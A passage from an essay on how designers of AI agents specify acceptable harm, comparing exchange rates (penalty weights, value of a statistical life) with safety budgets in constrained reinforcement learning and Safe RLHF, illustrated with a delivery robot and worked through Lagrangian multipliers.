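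Most people who call a value absolute do not seem to mean it literally. Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that many people gave up their absolute position when they had to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small and unlikely enough compared with the benefit. People can also refuse trade-offs to protect their reputations. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and keeping a million dollars for the hospital. Participants condemned the administrator for keeping the money, but they also thought less of one who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him at once. A company that writes "one injury = 5,000 deliveries" in a design document can expect the same reaction, so its engineers may keep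 quiet about a number they could supply.

### Asking for indifference

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options when their aims conflict, accept most of these findings but attribute them to the questions people were asked. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa (1976) set out the standard alternative, in which the analyst describes two concrete outcomes and changes one until the person has no preference between them.

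With the delivery robot, the analyst might start from the medium setting, with 1,400 deliveries and three collisions, and ask whether the designer would accept fewer deliveries to get down to two collisions. The designer would certainly accept 1,390 but not 1,000. The analyst narrows the gap until the designer hesitates, say at 1,300, which makes one collision worth 100 deliveries. The designer only compares numbers of deliveries and collisions, and never has to rate the importance of safety or invent a penalty.

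The analyst then checks the answer from another starting point. If a collision is always worth 100 deliveries, the designer should be indifferent between the fast setting (1,600 deliveries, eight collisions) and a robot with 1,100 deliveries and three collisions. Suppose the designer says instead that the second robot would need 1,300 deliveries to be equally good, which works out at 60 deliveries per collision. Either one of the answers is a mistake, or the designer cares less about each extra collision when there are already several. The designer has to decide which. If they do care less about each extra collision, a single penalty weight *w* cannot represent their view.

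*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists twelve errors that recur in practice. They include setting weights without regard to the range of outcomes, skipping consistency checks, and trying to calculate the "correct" trade-off when it is a matter of judgement. Another is padding the trade-off to be on the safe side, which leaves readers unable to tell how much of the number is padding.

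Indifference questions have a problem too, because the answers can imply different preferences from people's direct choices. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, asked people about two road safety programmes for a country with about 600 road deaths a year. One would reduce the deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one of the costs missing, and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

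The more expensive programme costs an extra $43 million and prevents 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 for each. Most people who chose between the programmes were willing to pay at least that much, while nearly all of those who filled in a cost were not. Both questions were concrete and explicitly about lives and dollars, and neither had the faults of the importance rating. People gave more weight to lives, relative to money, when choosing than when filling in a cost. An analyst can ask the designer both kinds of question, point out the conflict and have the designer resolve it, but the result will then partly reflect the discussion as well as what the designer thought beforehand.

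### The value of a statistical life

When governments decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they put a price on the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life. It applies to small changes in risk, not to saving a particular person from certain death. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each for a reduction in risk that prevents one expected death among them in a year. The total they would pay, $10 million, is the value of one statistical life.

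Government analysts in the 1960s and 1970s valued a life at the victim's lost earnings, a figure most people thought far too low. Economists now use three kinds of evidence: how much more employers pay for riskier jobs, after allowing for other differences between the jobs; what people spend on safer cars, bicycle helmets and smoke detectors; and surveys. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, accepts surveys only where there is no robust evidence from actual behaviour, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

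The Department of Transportation uses wage studies to set a dollar value on preventing a death. It found 15 studies that used a complete national count of deaths at work, and kept nine. Their estimates ran from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, and the department adopted the average, $9.1 million. It left out two studies, with estimates of about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high. The official figure therefore depends partly on what officials already considered plausible. Wage studies also assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are, and the department concedes that they may not.

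The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) now puts the figure at $14.2 million, after adjustments for prices and incomes. The US health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million for risks in 2026. Its high estimate of $21.5 million is more than three times its low estimate of $6.6 million.

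Officials also need prices for injuries, and the transport department sets these as fractions of the value of a statistical life. A minor injury counts as 0.003 of that value, a serious one as 0.105 and a critical one as 0.593. The fractions come from estimates of how much healthy life a victim loses to each kind of injury, because researchers don't have direct evidence of what people would pay to avoid injuries across the full range of severity.

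Knox and colleagues propose using such figures to write rewards in money. The reward for a drive would be the change in expected net profit for everyone it affects, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Every outcome would then be measured in the same unit, so nobody would need to invent weights. They say they were surprised by how many non-financial outcomes of driving already have a price, though they knew of no self-driving agent trained this way.

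For the delivery robot, suppose that each delivery is worth $6, that every collision costs $180 in repairs and delay, and that one collision in 100 causes a minor injury. With the health department's central value of a life and the transport department's fraction, a minor injury costs $42,300, which adds $423 to the average collision. The total is $603, the value of about 100 deliveries. It would be about 63 deliveries with the low value of a life and about 138 with the high one. Medium speed is best in all three cases, so the threefold uncertainty about the value of a life does not change which speed the robot should choose.

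A factual error could matter more. If one collision in 20 caused a minor injury, the central value would equate a collision with about 380 deliveries, and the slow setting would be best. The designer can check that rate against accident records without asking anyone what an injury is worth.

Some outcomes are hard to express in money. Knox and colleagues tried to define three parts of a driving reward and had trouble with all of them. Penalties for breaking the law include fines, time in court and possibly time in prison, with no obvious way to add them up. Passengers may feel afraid when a car brakes late, even if it was never in danger. Progress towards the destination is also hard to define. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but most passengers would much prefer the second car. Even good questions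 won't help a designer decide how much of the reward a collision should cancel if the designer can't say what the reward measures.

Official prices can also change for political reasons. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on some of the health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) notes that this in effect gave them no monetary value in the analysis. The UK government warns that an appraisal without a price for risks to life treats safety as worth nothing. In February the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026), which regulates consumer goods in the US, withdrew its own 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life. It cited weak evidence and said the agency could appear to be inflating benefits to justify rules it wanted. Official figures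 are not neutral facts, as these disputes show, but officials could dispute them only because someone had published a number or a method.

### What better questions can fix

Several of the failures happen because people were asked bad questions about what a harm is worth, or weren't asked at all. These include the driving penalties, which designers chose to make training work, importance ratings that ignore the range of outcomes, and part of the bird result. An analyst can prevent or at least expose these errors by describing complete outcomes in natural units, varying the amount of harm and checking the answers against each other. Many people who refuse to trade also become less firm when they think about particular cases.

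Some problems remain even when the questions are well designed. People still give different rates when they choose between outcomes than when they fill in a missing number, and survey answers still don't grow in proportion to the risk. Some people will still refuse to give a rate after careful thought. They may believe that a company has no right to injure a bystander for the sake of other people's parcels, whatever the price, and an analyst can't treat that moral view as an error to correct.

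Asking good questions also doesn't settle whose answer to use. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in a self-driving car, and expect the right weights to vary by region. The robot's owner and the people who share the pavement with it might each give a stable, well-considered rate, yet their rates could differ widely.

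Official figures help with deaths and injuries, but much less with other harms. A chatbot developer can't use wage studies to work out how many refusals of harmless requests are as bad as one harmful answer. The developer can still ask people to compare concrete outcomes, but has no evidence from real choices to check their answers against.

With help, many designers can probably give a range of exchange rates, so the claim that they cannot state exchange rates is too strong. The evidence gives little reason to trust a single figure, but a range may be enough. The designer can train the robot at the lowest and highest rates they could defend, and if it behaves the same way at both, the uncertainty doesn't matter. With a range of 60 to 300 deliveries per collision, the robot will move at medium speed at the low rate and slowly at the high rate. The designer then has to decide whether avoiding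 two collisions is worth 400 deliveries.

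## Whether designers can say how much harm is acceptable

A designer who hesitates over that trade may find it easier to name a ceiling, as proponents of budgets expect. But a ceiling, like an exchange rate, should stay the same when the question is reworded or the designer sees the results. Poor questions can produce unreliable ceilings too, and "How many collisions are acceptable?" is a poor question because it leaves so much unspecified.

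### What a ceiling has to specify

Someone has to decide whether a robot brushing a hedge counts as a collision, and whether pinning a pedestrian against a wall for ten seconds counts as one collision or ten. Safety Gym, a benchmark by Ray and colleagues, counts by time step. A robot that stays in a danger zone for ten steps is counted ten times, while one that bumps a vase and moves straight on is counted once.

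Safety Gym records a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one in their experiments. The cost was 1 for any step in which the robot did something unsafe, and the ceiling was an average of 25 per 1,000-step run. A step spent touching a vase therefore used as much of the budget as a step spent touching a moving obstacle, which is an exchange rate of one to one between two kinds of harm. If the moving obstacles stood for toddlers, the robot would still hit a toddler rather than a vase whenever it gained more by doing so. If it hit both in the same step, the cost would still be 1. Separate ceilings would avoid this, but the designer would then have to state one for people, one for parked cars, one for garden walls and so on.

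The denominator, such as hours or deliveries, matters as much as the event being counted. Two collisions per thousand hours sounds strict for one robot, but a fleet of 500 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would have 2,000 collisions a year at that rate. If a robot makes 1,200 deliveries per thousand hours, the same ceiling equals one collision per 600 deliveries. If better software later doubled deliveries per hour, the per-delivery ceiling would allow four collisions per thousand hours, while the hourly ceiling would still allow two. Customers might reasonably count collisions per delivery, but people who share the pavement with the robot have more reason to count them per hour.

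Chatbots raise the same issue, since a developer can count unsafe answers per reply, per conversation or per user. *TRACE* (2026), on safety over long conversations, points out that small risks at each turn add up. The chance of at least one unsafe answer can be as high as the sum of the chances at each turn. With a 1% chance at each of 20 turns, that sum is 20%, and if the turns are independent the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A developer may accept a 1% risk per reply but not an 18% risk per conversation.

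The designer also has to choose whether to limit average harm or set a stricter limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which an agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and collect no more of either. If average damage is limited to five, the solution is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. Damage then averages five, but about one run in six has none and about one in seven has more than ten. If the limit applies to every run, the agent goes left exactly five times and then right. Both policies average five units of reward and five of damage, so comparing those averages doesn't distinguish them.

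A ceiling can also apply to a probability, such as the chance that a trip includes any collision. If the robot averages 0.01 collisions per trip, at most 1% of its trips can include one, because each of those trips adds at least one collision to the total. The reverse doesn't hold, because a robot that has ten collisions on each of 1% of its trips averages 0.1 per trip. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable limit on expected harm can guarantee a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region, but the two limits are not equivalent.

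*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the strictest version in common use, which requires total harm to stay under the ceiling with probability 1. Under this rule, the delivery robot would have to stay parked after its second collision until the thousand hours ran out. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a less strict scheme, which turns the remaining budget into a limit on the harm from the next action.

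People may still be able to state ceilings, but "two" is an incomplete answer, and people who give it may differ by a large factor in how much harm they would accept.

### Turning a budget into a frequency

Roy and colleagues concede that thresholds can be hard to guess. They give the example of researchers working with simulated walking robots, who first trained an agent with no constraint to see the typical range of costs. The researchers then chose ceilings for their experiments, rather than starting from a level of harm they considered acceptable.

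Roy and colleagues' remedy is the zero-or-one indicator cost, which removes an obscurity in how training programs add up costs. Many programs count later costs for less by multiplying the cost at step *t* by γ*ᵗ*, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. The expected total is then

expected discounted cost = *Z* × (share of steps on which the event happens),

where *Z* is the sum of all the weights γ*ᵗ* and the share gives earlier steps more weight. Over a very long run *Z* is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. A limit of 10% on jumping thus becomes a limit of 10 in one program and 100 in another. Few people could guess either number, but anyone can understand 10%. Dividing by *Z* recovers the percentage, and in practice Roy and colleagues simply take the average over the steps the agent has just experienced.

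The ceiling is now a number between 0 and 1, and its meaning doesn't depend on the program's settings. Roy and colleagues note that the designer can also reverse a requirement, from "rarely do this" to "usually do this", by swapping the zeros and ones. They add that the number describes the agent's behaviour only if the constraint binds and training finds a policy that meets it.

*ProbGuard* (2026) uses the same kind of unit for language models. It has the model finish a half-written answer many times and estimates the risk that the answer will turn out unsafe as the share of finished answers that a judge marks as unsafe. A developer could state a ceiling on that share without knowing how the model works.

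A frequency can still be misleading. Roy and colleagues required their character to keep off lava in 99% of steps, so a character that needs 100 steps to reach its goal could touch lava once in every episode and still comply. An indicator also doesn't measure severity, so a scratch and a broken leg both count as one injury. The designer can fix this by setting separate ceilings or by counting worse injuries more heavily, but the second option brings back weights, at least between injuries.

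### Ceilings on a learned score

For many harms nobody has written a rule that a program could use to recognise the event, which is why some chatbot developers put the ceiling on a learned harmfulness score. To build one, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, hired workers to label each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then to say which of two answers to the same prompt was more harmful. From these judgements they trained a model that gives each answer a score *C*. The scores are meant to predict the comparisons through the formula

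P(people judge A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*C*(A) − *C*(B)))).

The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't establish which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues gave a score of 0 to an imagined answer exactly on the border, then used the labels to train the model to score unsafe answers above 0 and safe ones below.

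That sets the zero point, but the rest of the scale is still hard to interpret. By the formula, people would judge an answer that scores −3 less harmful than the borderline answer about 95% of the time. The score reflects how reliably people rank one answer above another, so an answer that scores 6 needn't do twice as much harm as one that scores 3.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to score below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average score instead. The limit was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. The share of harmful answers can still vary a lot under a limit of −3. If every answer scores −3, the model rates none of them as unsafe. If 90% score −5 and 10% score +15, the average is also −3, but one answer in ten is very harmful.

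Dai and colleagues had people label the chatbot's answers to a set of test prompts. The share labeled harmful fell from 53% before training to 2.45% after the third round. A safety budget is supposed to contain a number like 2.45%, but the researchers measured that rate after training, and the number they had set as the budget was −3.

Later work has mostly kept the learned score. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) sets the threshold to zero "for simplicity". *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the harmfulness model that Dai and colleagues released and leaves the threshold to the user. In their 2025 paper on high-confidence constraints, Chittepu and colleagues trained a harmfulness model on comparisons alone, without the extra terms for the labels. They still treated scores above zero as harmful, although nothing in that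 training makes zero the border. They also tried thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. In a single trial at each, their method met all five and the original method missed the last two. This result helps in choosing an algorithm, but not in deciding whether −7 or −9 is safe enough.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that even Dai and colleagues' zero does not reliably separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Five answers to one prompt yield five safety labels but ten pairwise comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The model has to score one of two harmless answers as more harmful, which can push that answer's score above zero. For example, a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and the reply was to call a locksmith or wait. People had labelled this reply safe, but the original model scored it as unsafe. The paper drops the comparisons and trains on yes-or-no labels,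 with scores between 0 and 1. If those scores are accurate on average, as those from Han's uncorrected scorer were not, their mean estimates the share of unsafe answers, so the ceiling can again be expressed in natural units.

Other successors reject limits on an average. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tunes language models under a limit on a probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average can hide rare but severe harms. It therefore compares the whole spread of the new model's harmfulness scores with that of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. It ranks both sets of scores from lowest to highest and requires the new model's to be lower by a set total. A developer can give extra weight to the worst answers, which the paper suggests for medical uses.

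Designers who use a reference model instead of naming an acceptable level must still choose how much improvement to require, as a number on the learned scale. The reference may also be a poor standard. Dai and colleagues' starting model gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts, so a model could be much better than that and still be unacceptable. As written, the requirement counts only the places where the new model scores lower, so a large improvement among mild answers could make up for worse ones at the extreme, unless the developer's weights prevent it.

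### Levels that depend on what they cost

Proponents of budgets complain that designers don't know a penalty's effect before training, but two papers describe a similar problem with ceilings. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie and colleagues, 2023) observes that developers often have to train a model under a requirement to find out how it affects performance. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) says that designers often don't know the right ceilings in advance and may start with ones that are too strict, too loose or impossible to meet.

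The two papers' examples are not equally strong evidence against budgets. In one, many users share a fixed total, and working out each user's share is part of the problem, so it is no surprise that nobody knows the shares beforehand. In another, the agent has to satisfy several human preferences, each to a minimum level, and the right minimums are unknown because people's preferences vary. The papers also mention robots that train in simulation, where the safety limits differ from those for the real machine. Both papers respond by letting training loosen the limits, with a penalty the designer sets.

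Experimenters have the same difficulty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) says that researchers usually set a separate threshold for each task, based on its difficulty, because a threshold that is too loose or too tight is uninformative. In a test of a single threshold of 20 on six tasks, rewards on two of them, pushing a box and pressing buttons, fell to nearly zero with every method. Adjusting the threshold to the task is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it would be an odd way to decide how much harm is acceptable, because it permits more harm when the task is harder to do safely.

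The delivery robot shows why designers might revise a ceiling. Suppose a designer who hasn't seen the table of settings asks for at most half a collision per thousand hours. The robot can then do no better than run slowly half the time and stay parked the other half, which makes 500 deliveries. After seeing this, the designer may decide that one collision is tolerable, since it would double the deliveries. A critic would say that the designer never knew the acceptable level. A proponent could reply that a true requirement doesn't change, and that the company shouldn't use the robot if it can't pay for itself within the limit. The critic is right about designers who raise the limit to 1, since they have been weighing collisions against deliveries, but the proponent is right about those who keep it at 0.5 after seeing the result, because they do have a requirement.

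Some limits also change with the circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway, where the safe distance between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. An experienced driver keeps to such limits without being able to write them down. The survey covers methods that infer them from what experts do. A program trains an agent, finds situations that the agent enters and the experts don't, marks them as forbidden, and repeats until the agent behaves like the experts. Many combinations of a reward and a limit would explain the same driving, so most of these methods can help a designer who can't describe a limit only if the reward is already known.

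### Where official levels come from

Designers who can't always produce a level themselves could perhaps borrow one from governments, which have been setting acceptable risks for decades. The most famous level is one in a million, but Kathryn Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traced its history and concluded that it was essentially arbitrary. Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, needed a risk of cancer low enough to treat as "virtual safety". They suggested one in 100 million, and said that other arbitrary definitions would do as well. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed the same figure in 1973 for traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat, then relaxed it to one in a million in 1977. The agency meant this as a risk too low to bother with, not the most that anyone should have to bear.

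Regulators also apply the same number to different periods. American regulators usually apply one in a million to the risk over a lifetime. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), regards a risk of death below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Over 70 years, that annual risk adds up to about 70 in a million.

The British guidance also sets upper limits of one in 1,000 per year for workers and one in 10,000 per year for members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of others. The limit for workers is roughly the risk that people in the most dangerous ordinary jobs already faced. Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, an employer must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. A safety budget creates no similar pressure, because an agent that is under its budget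 gains nothing by causing less harm.

Aviation has an acceptable level of risk with a clearer derivation. European guidance on certifying large aircraft starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents were due to failures in the aircraft's systems, which gives a rate of one per ten million hours. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divides the risk equally among them, so each may happen at most once in a billion flight hours. The steps are open to question, including the assumption of 100 failures, but unlike a threshold of −3, the guidance's limit comes with a stated event, denominator and starting point.

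Official levels are therefore partly arbitrary and partly a record of what people already put up with. A proponent of budgets can accept that, because an arbitrary level, like a speed limit, can still be useful if everyone knows it and keeps to it. But the level doesn't show that the people who chose it already knew how much harm is acceptable.

### Whether people's answers hold still

Psychologists have found that people's attitudes to a risk depend on how it is described. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that about one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a death, and others that the chance of dying in a crash over 50 years of driving is about 1 in 100. The two figures describe the same danger. About 10% of the first group said they expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% of the second.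 This suggests that a designer who thinks in single trips will tolerate more risk than one who thinks in years, though the experiment didn't ask anyone to name an acceptable risk.

People can also react to the count and neglect the denominator. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, found that people rated a disease as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100. Stating harm in natural units, such as deaths, doesn't prevent this mistake.

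Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) came closer to asking for a ceiling in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* They asked 499 people in China whether different rates of traffic deaths and injuries were acceptable, either for self-driving cars or for human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally acceptable. But half of the respondents accepted the risk only when it was about 100 times lower than the current traffic risk. The acceptable level therefore differs about twentyfold depending on whether "acceptable" means as tolerable as driving is today or acceptable to half of the respondents.

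Numbers that people have just seen can shift their answers too. Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people to estimate yearly deaths from various causes. Those who were first told that car accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year generally gave higher estimates than those who were first told that electrocution killed about 1,000. These were estimates of fact, and judgments about what is acceptable might behave differently. Still, researchers who train an unconstrained agent before choosing a ceiling also see a number first. A ceiling of two collisions may seem strict if they have just watched the fast robot have eight, but lax if they have just watched the slow one have a single collision.

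These findings are weaker evidence against ceilings than the findings on prices are against exchange rates. Tversky and colleagues got people to contradict themselves about a trade between lives and money, while the seat-belt and mortality experiments measured intentions and impressions. None of the studies tested engineers setting a limit for a machine. Still, the findings undercut the idea that ceilings are reliable simply because people understand the units. As with exchange rates, the remedy is to ask the designer in several ways (per trip and per year, as a rate and as a count for the whole fleet) and have them resolve the conflicts.

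### When someone else supplies the level

Proponents can answer much of this well by pointing out that designers often don't have to come up with the level themselves. A contract may require a service to be available 99.9% of the time, and an aircraft maker doesn't leave its engineers to decide how many crashes are acceptable. In such cases the designer can state the level reliably by looking it up. Exchange rates can rarely be looked up, except where a government has put a price on deaths and injuries.

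Designers can also base the acceptable level of harm on human performance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. To turn that standard into a number, someone still has to decide how often such drivers crash. Knox and colleagues found that crash rates differ widely between age groups, and an average across all drivers includes drunk and distracted drivers. People may also want machines to be safer than humans. Liu, Yang and Xu's respondents wanted them to be several times safer.

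The reply works best for harms that already had a regulator or a track record before AI agents existed. The designer of a delivery robot can draw on road safety and insurance records. A chatbot developer has much less to draw on, and researchers chose the ceilings in the published experiments (10% harmful help, an average score of −3) themselves. For harms like these, the designer has to choose a ceiling, often after seeing how much reward each one allows.

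## How a budget implies an exchange rate

A designer who chooses a ceiling after seeing how much reward each one allows is using a trade-off curve. Critics of budgets point out that this curve has a slope at every ceiling, which is the extra reward that one more unit of harm would allow. The slope is therefore an exchange rate (economists call it a shadow price), and it exists whether or not the designer looks at it. The mathematics is sound, but it is much easier to work out the rate from a budget than the budget from a rate.

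### The budget problem as a linear programme

A policy covers every situation the agent might meet, which makes the budget problem look hard. It gets simpler if we describe a policy by how often the agent does each thing. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the share of its time that the agent spends in situation *s* taking action *a*. If that step brings reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and cost *c*(*s*, *a*), then, adding over all situations and actions,

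average reward = Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

average cost = Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *c*(*s*, *a*).

Both are linear, since doubling a share doubles its contribution. No share can be negative, the shares must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each situation as often as it leaves it. Those conditions are linear too, and so is the budget, which says that average cost can't exceed *d*. Maximising a linear quantity under linear limits is a linear programme, a standard problem that can be solved efficiently. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* sets out a version in which later steps count for less, and there the possible shares also depend on where the agent starts. The solution converts back into a policy in which the agent, in situation *s*, takes action *a* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the total share for *s*.

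The delivery robot has only four shares to choose, the fractions of its hours that it spends parked (P), slow (S), medium (M) and fast (F). Its linear programme is:

- maximise 1,000S + 1,400M + 1,600F
- subject to S + 3M + 8F ≤ *d*
- and P + S + M + F = 1, with no share below zero.

For a budget of 2, the solution is S = M = ½, the even mix that makes 1,200 deliveries.

Writing the problem this way also shows that the trade-off curve is concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. This is because averaging the shares of two policies always gives another possible set of shares, whose reward and cost are the averages of the original two. Because the curve is concave, each extra collision allowed adds no more deliveries than the one before. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved the same in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality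 Gap* for agents whose situations and actions vary continuously, like a robot's position and speed.

### Why the multiplier equals the slope

The next step is to move the budget into the score. For any λ of zero or more, define

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − *d*).

The Lagrangian subtracts λ from a policy's reward for each unit of cost over the budget *d* and adds λ for each unit under. Since λ*d* is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest Lagrangian is the best one at an exchange rate of λ.

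Write V(*d*) for the highest reward attainable within the budget, and g(λ) for the highest value of the Lagrangian. Then g(λ) is never less than V(*d*), because the best policy within the budget scores its full reward plus any credit for unused budget. Each λ therefore gives an upper limit on what the budget allows. For the robot with a budget of 2:

- at λ = 100, medium scores highest, with 1,400 − 100 × (3 − 2) = 1,300
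- at λ = 200, slow and medium tie at 1,200
- at λ = 300, slow scores highest, with 1,000 + 300 × (2 − 1) = 1,300.

At λ = 200, the limit reaches its lowest value, 1,200, which is exactly what the robot can achieve. The λ that gives the lowest limit is the optimal multiplier, λ*. In many optimisation problems, even the lowest limit is higher than what can be achieved, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap if rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly inside the budget. Their proof relies on the curve being concave. It covers every kind of policy, but they also show that restricting the agent to neural networks changes the result very little if the networks are flexible enough.

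Now change the budget from *d* to some other level *d*′. The best policy for the new budget has reward V(*d*′) and a cost of at most *d*′. Scored with the old budget and λ*, it can't beat V(*d*), which is the highest score available there. Rearranging gives

V(*d*′) ≤ V(*d*) + λ*(*d*′ − *d*).

So each unit added to the budget raises reward by at most λ*, and each unit taken away lowers it by at least λ*. Raising the robot's budget from 2 to 4 collisions can add at most 400 deliveries, and actually adds 240. Cutting it from 2 to half a collision must lose at least 300, and actually loses 700. If the curve has a single slope at *d*, that slope must equal λ*, because small increases show it is at most λ* and small cuts show it is at least λ*. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives this proof for optimisation problems in general.

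A training program meets a harm budget by adjusting a multiplier. The critics' central claim is that this multiplier's optimal value is the rate at which the agent gives up reward to avoid harm under that budget.

### The robot's implied rates

The table shows the implied exchange rate for every budget the robot could have.

| Budget (collisions per 1,000 hours) | Best policy | Implied rate (deliveries per collision) |
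|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Parked and slow, mixed | 1,000 |
| Exactly 1 | Slow | 200 to 1,000 |
| Between 1 and 3 | Slow and medium, mixed | 200 |
| Exactly 3 | Medium | 40 to 200 |
| Between 3 and 8 | Medium and fast, mixed | 40 |
| Exactly 8 | Fast | 0 to 40 |
| Above 8 | Fast | 0 |

Raising the budget from 1 collision to 3, for instance, adds 400 deliveries, or 200 per collision. The curve has a corner at 3. Tightening the budget slightly from there would lose 200 deliveries per collision, and loosening it would gain only 40, so any rate from 40 to 200 fits. A budget of zero fits any rate of 1,000 or more. A budget above 8 doesn't bind, so its multiplier is zero.

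MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the documentation for a commercial optimisation program, describes the same pattern for linear programmes in general. As a limit moves, the best attainable value changes at a constant rate, the shadow price, until the limit reaches a breakpoint, where the rate changes.

This much is hard for a proponent of budgets to deny. A designer who writes 2 instead of 2.1 has turned down 20 deliveries to avoid a tenth of a collision, and one who writes 2 instead of 1.9 has accepted a tenth of a collision for 20 deliveries. (Whether either of them *values* a collision at 200 deliveries is a separate question.)

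A second budget would have its own multiplier, and dividing one multiplier by the other gives an exchange rate between the two harms. Suppose the robot had separate ceilings for hitting people and hitting garden walls, and that allowing one more collision with a person would make 600 more deliveries possible, while allowing one more with a wall would make 20 more possible. The two ceilings together would then imply that one collision with a person is equivalent to 30 with walls, even though the designer never had to state that rate.

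### Getting back from the rate to the budget

If every budget has a rate, perhaps the designer could state only the rate. Paternain and colleagues seem to encourage this when they write that penalty weights and constraint levels "trace the same Pareto front" (the same set of best trade-offs). They add that the relationship between weights and levels isn't trivial, and that levels are often much simpler to specify. Two years later, the same four researchers published a paper on how far the two formulations differ.

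In the table, budgets of 1.1, 2 and 2.9 all imply 200 deliveries per collision, so an engineer who knew only the rate couldn't tell whether the robot should have about one collision or about three. Conversely, a budget at a corner doesn't determine a single rate, since every rate between 40 and 200 leads to medium speed and three collisions.

Training at the implied rate doesn't solve this, because slow and medium tie at 200. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states that, in general, every policy that is best for the budget is also among the best at the optimal multiplier, but a policy that is among the best at that multiplier may not be best for the budget.

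*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy", and compares it to a mistake in rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each option a third of the time, she can play anything, even rock every time, and still break even on average. But if Bob changes his strategy, he can exploit hers unless she also plays at random. Knowing the equilibrium multiplier is like knowing Bob's strategy, because it makes many responses equally good but doesn't identify which one belongs to the equilibrium.

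Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which all policies tie. An agent patrols three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at R1, at least a third at R2, and as much of the rest as possible at R0. The agent can solve the problem by tossing a coin to choose each move, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

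Fixed weights can replace the two requirements. The agent then earns 1 for each step at R0, *w*₁ for each step at R1 and *w*₂ for each step at R2.

- If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at R0, which leaves too little for the other two.
- If *w*₁ is above 1 and larger than *w*₂, it stays at R1 forever. If *w*₂ is the larger, it stays at R2.
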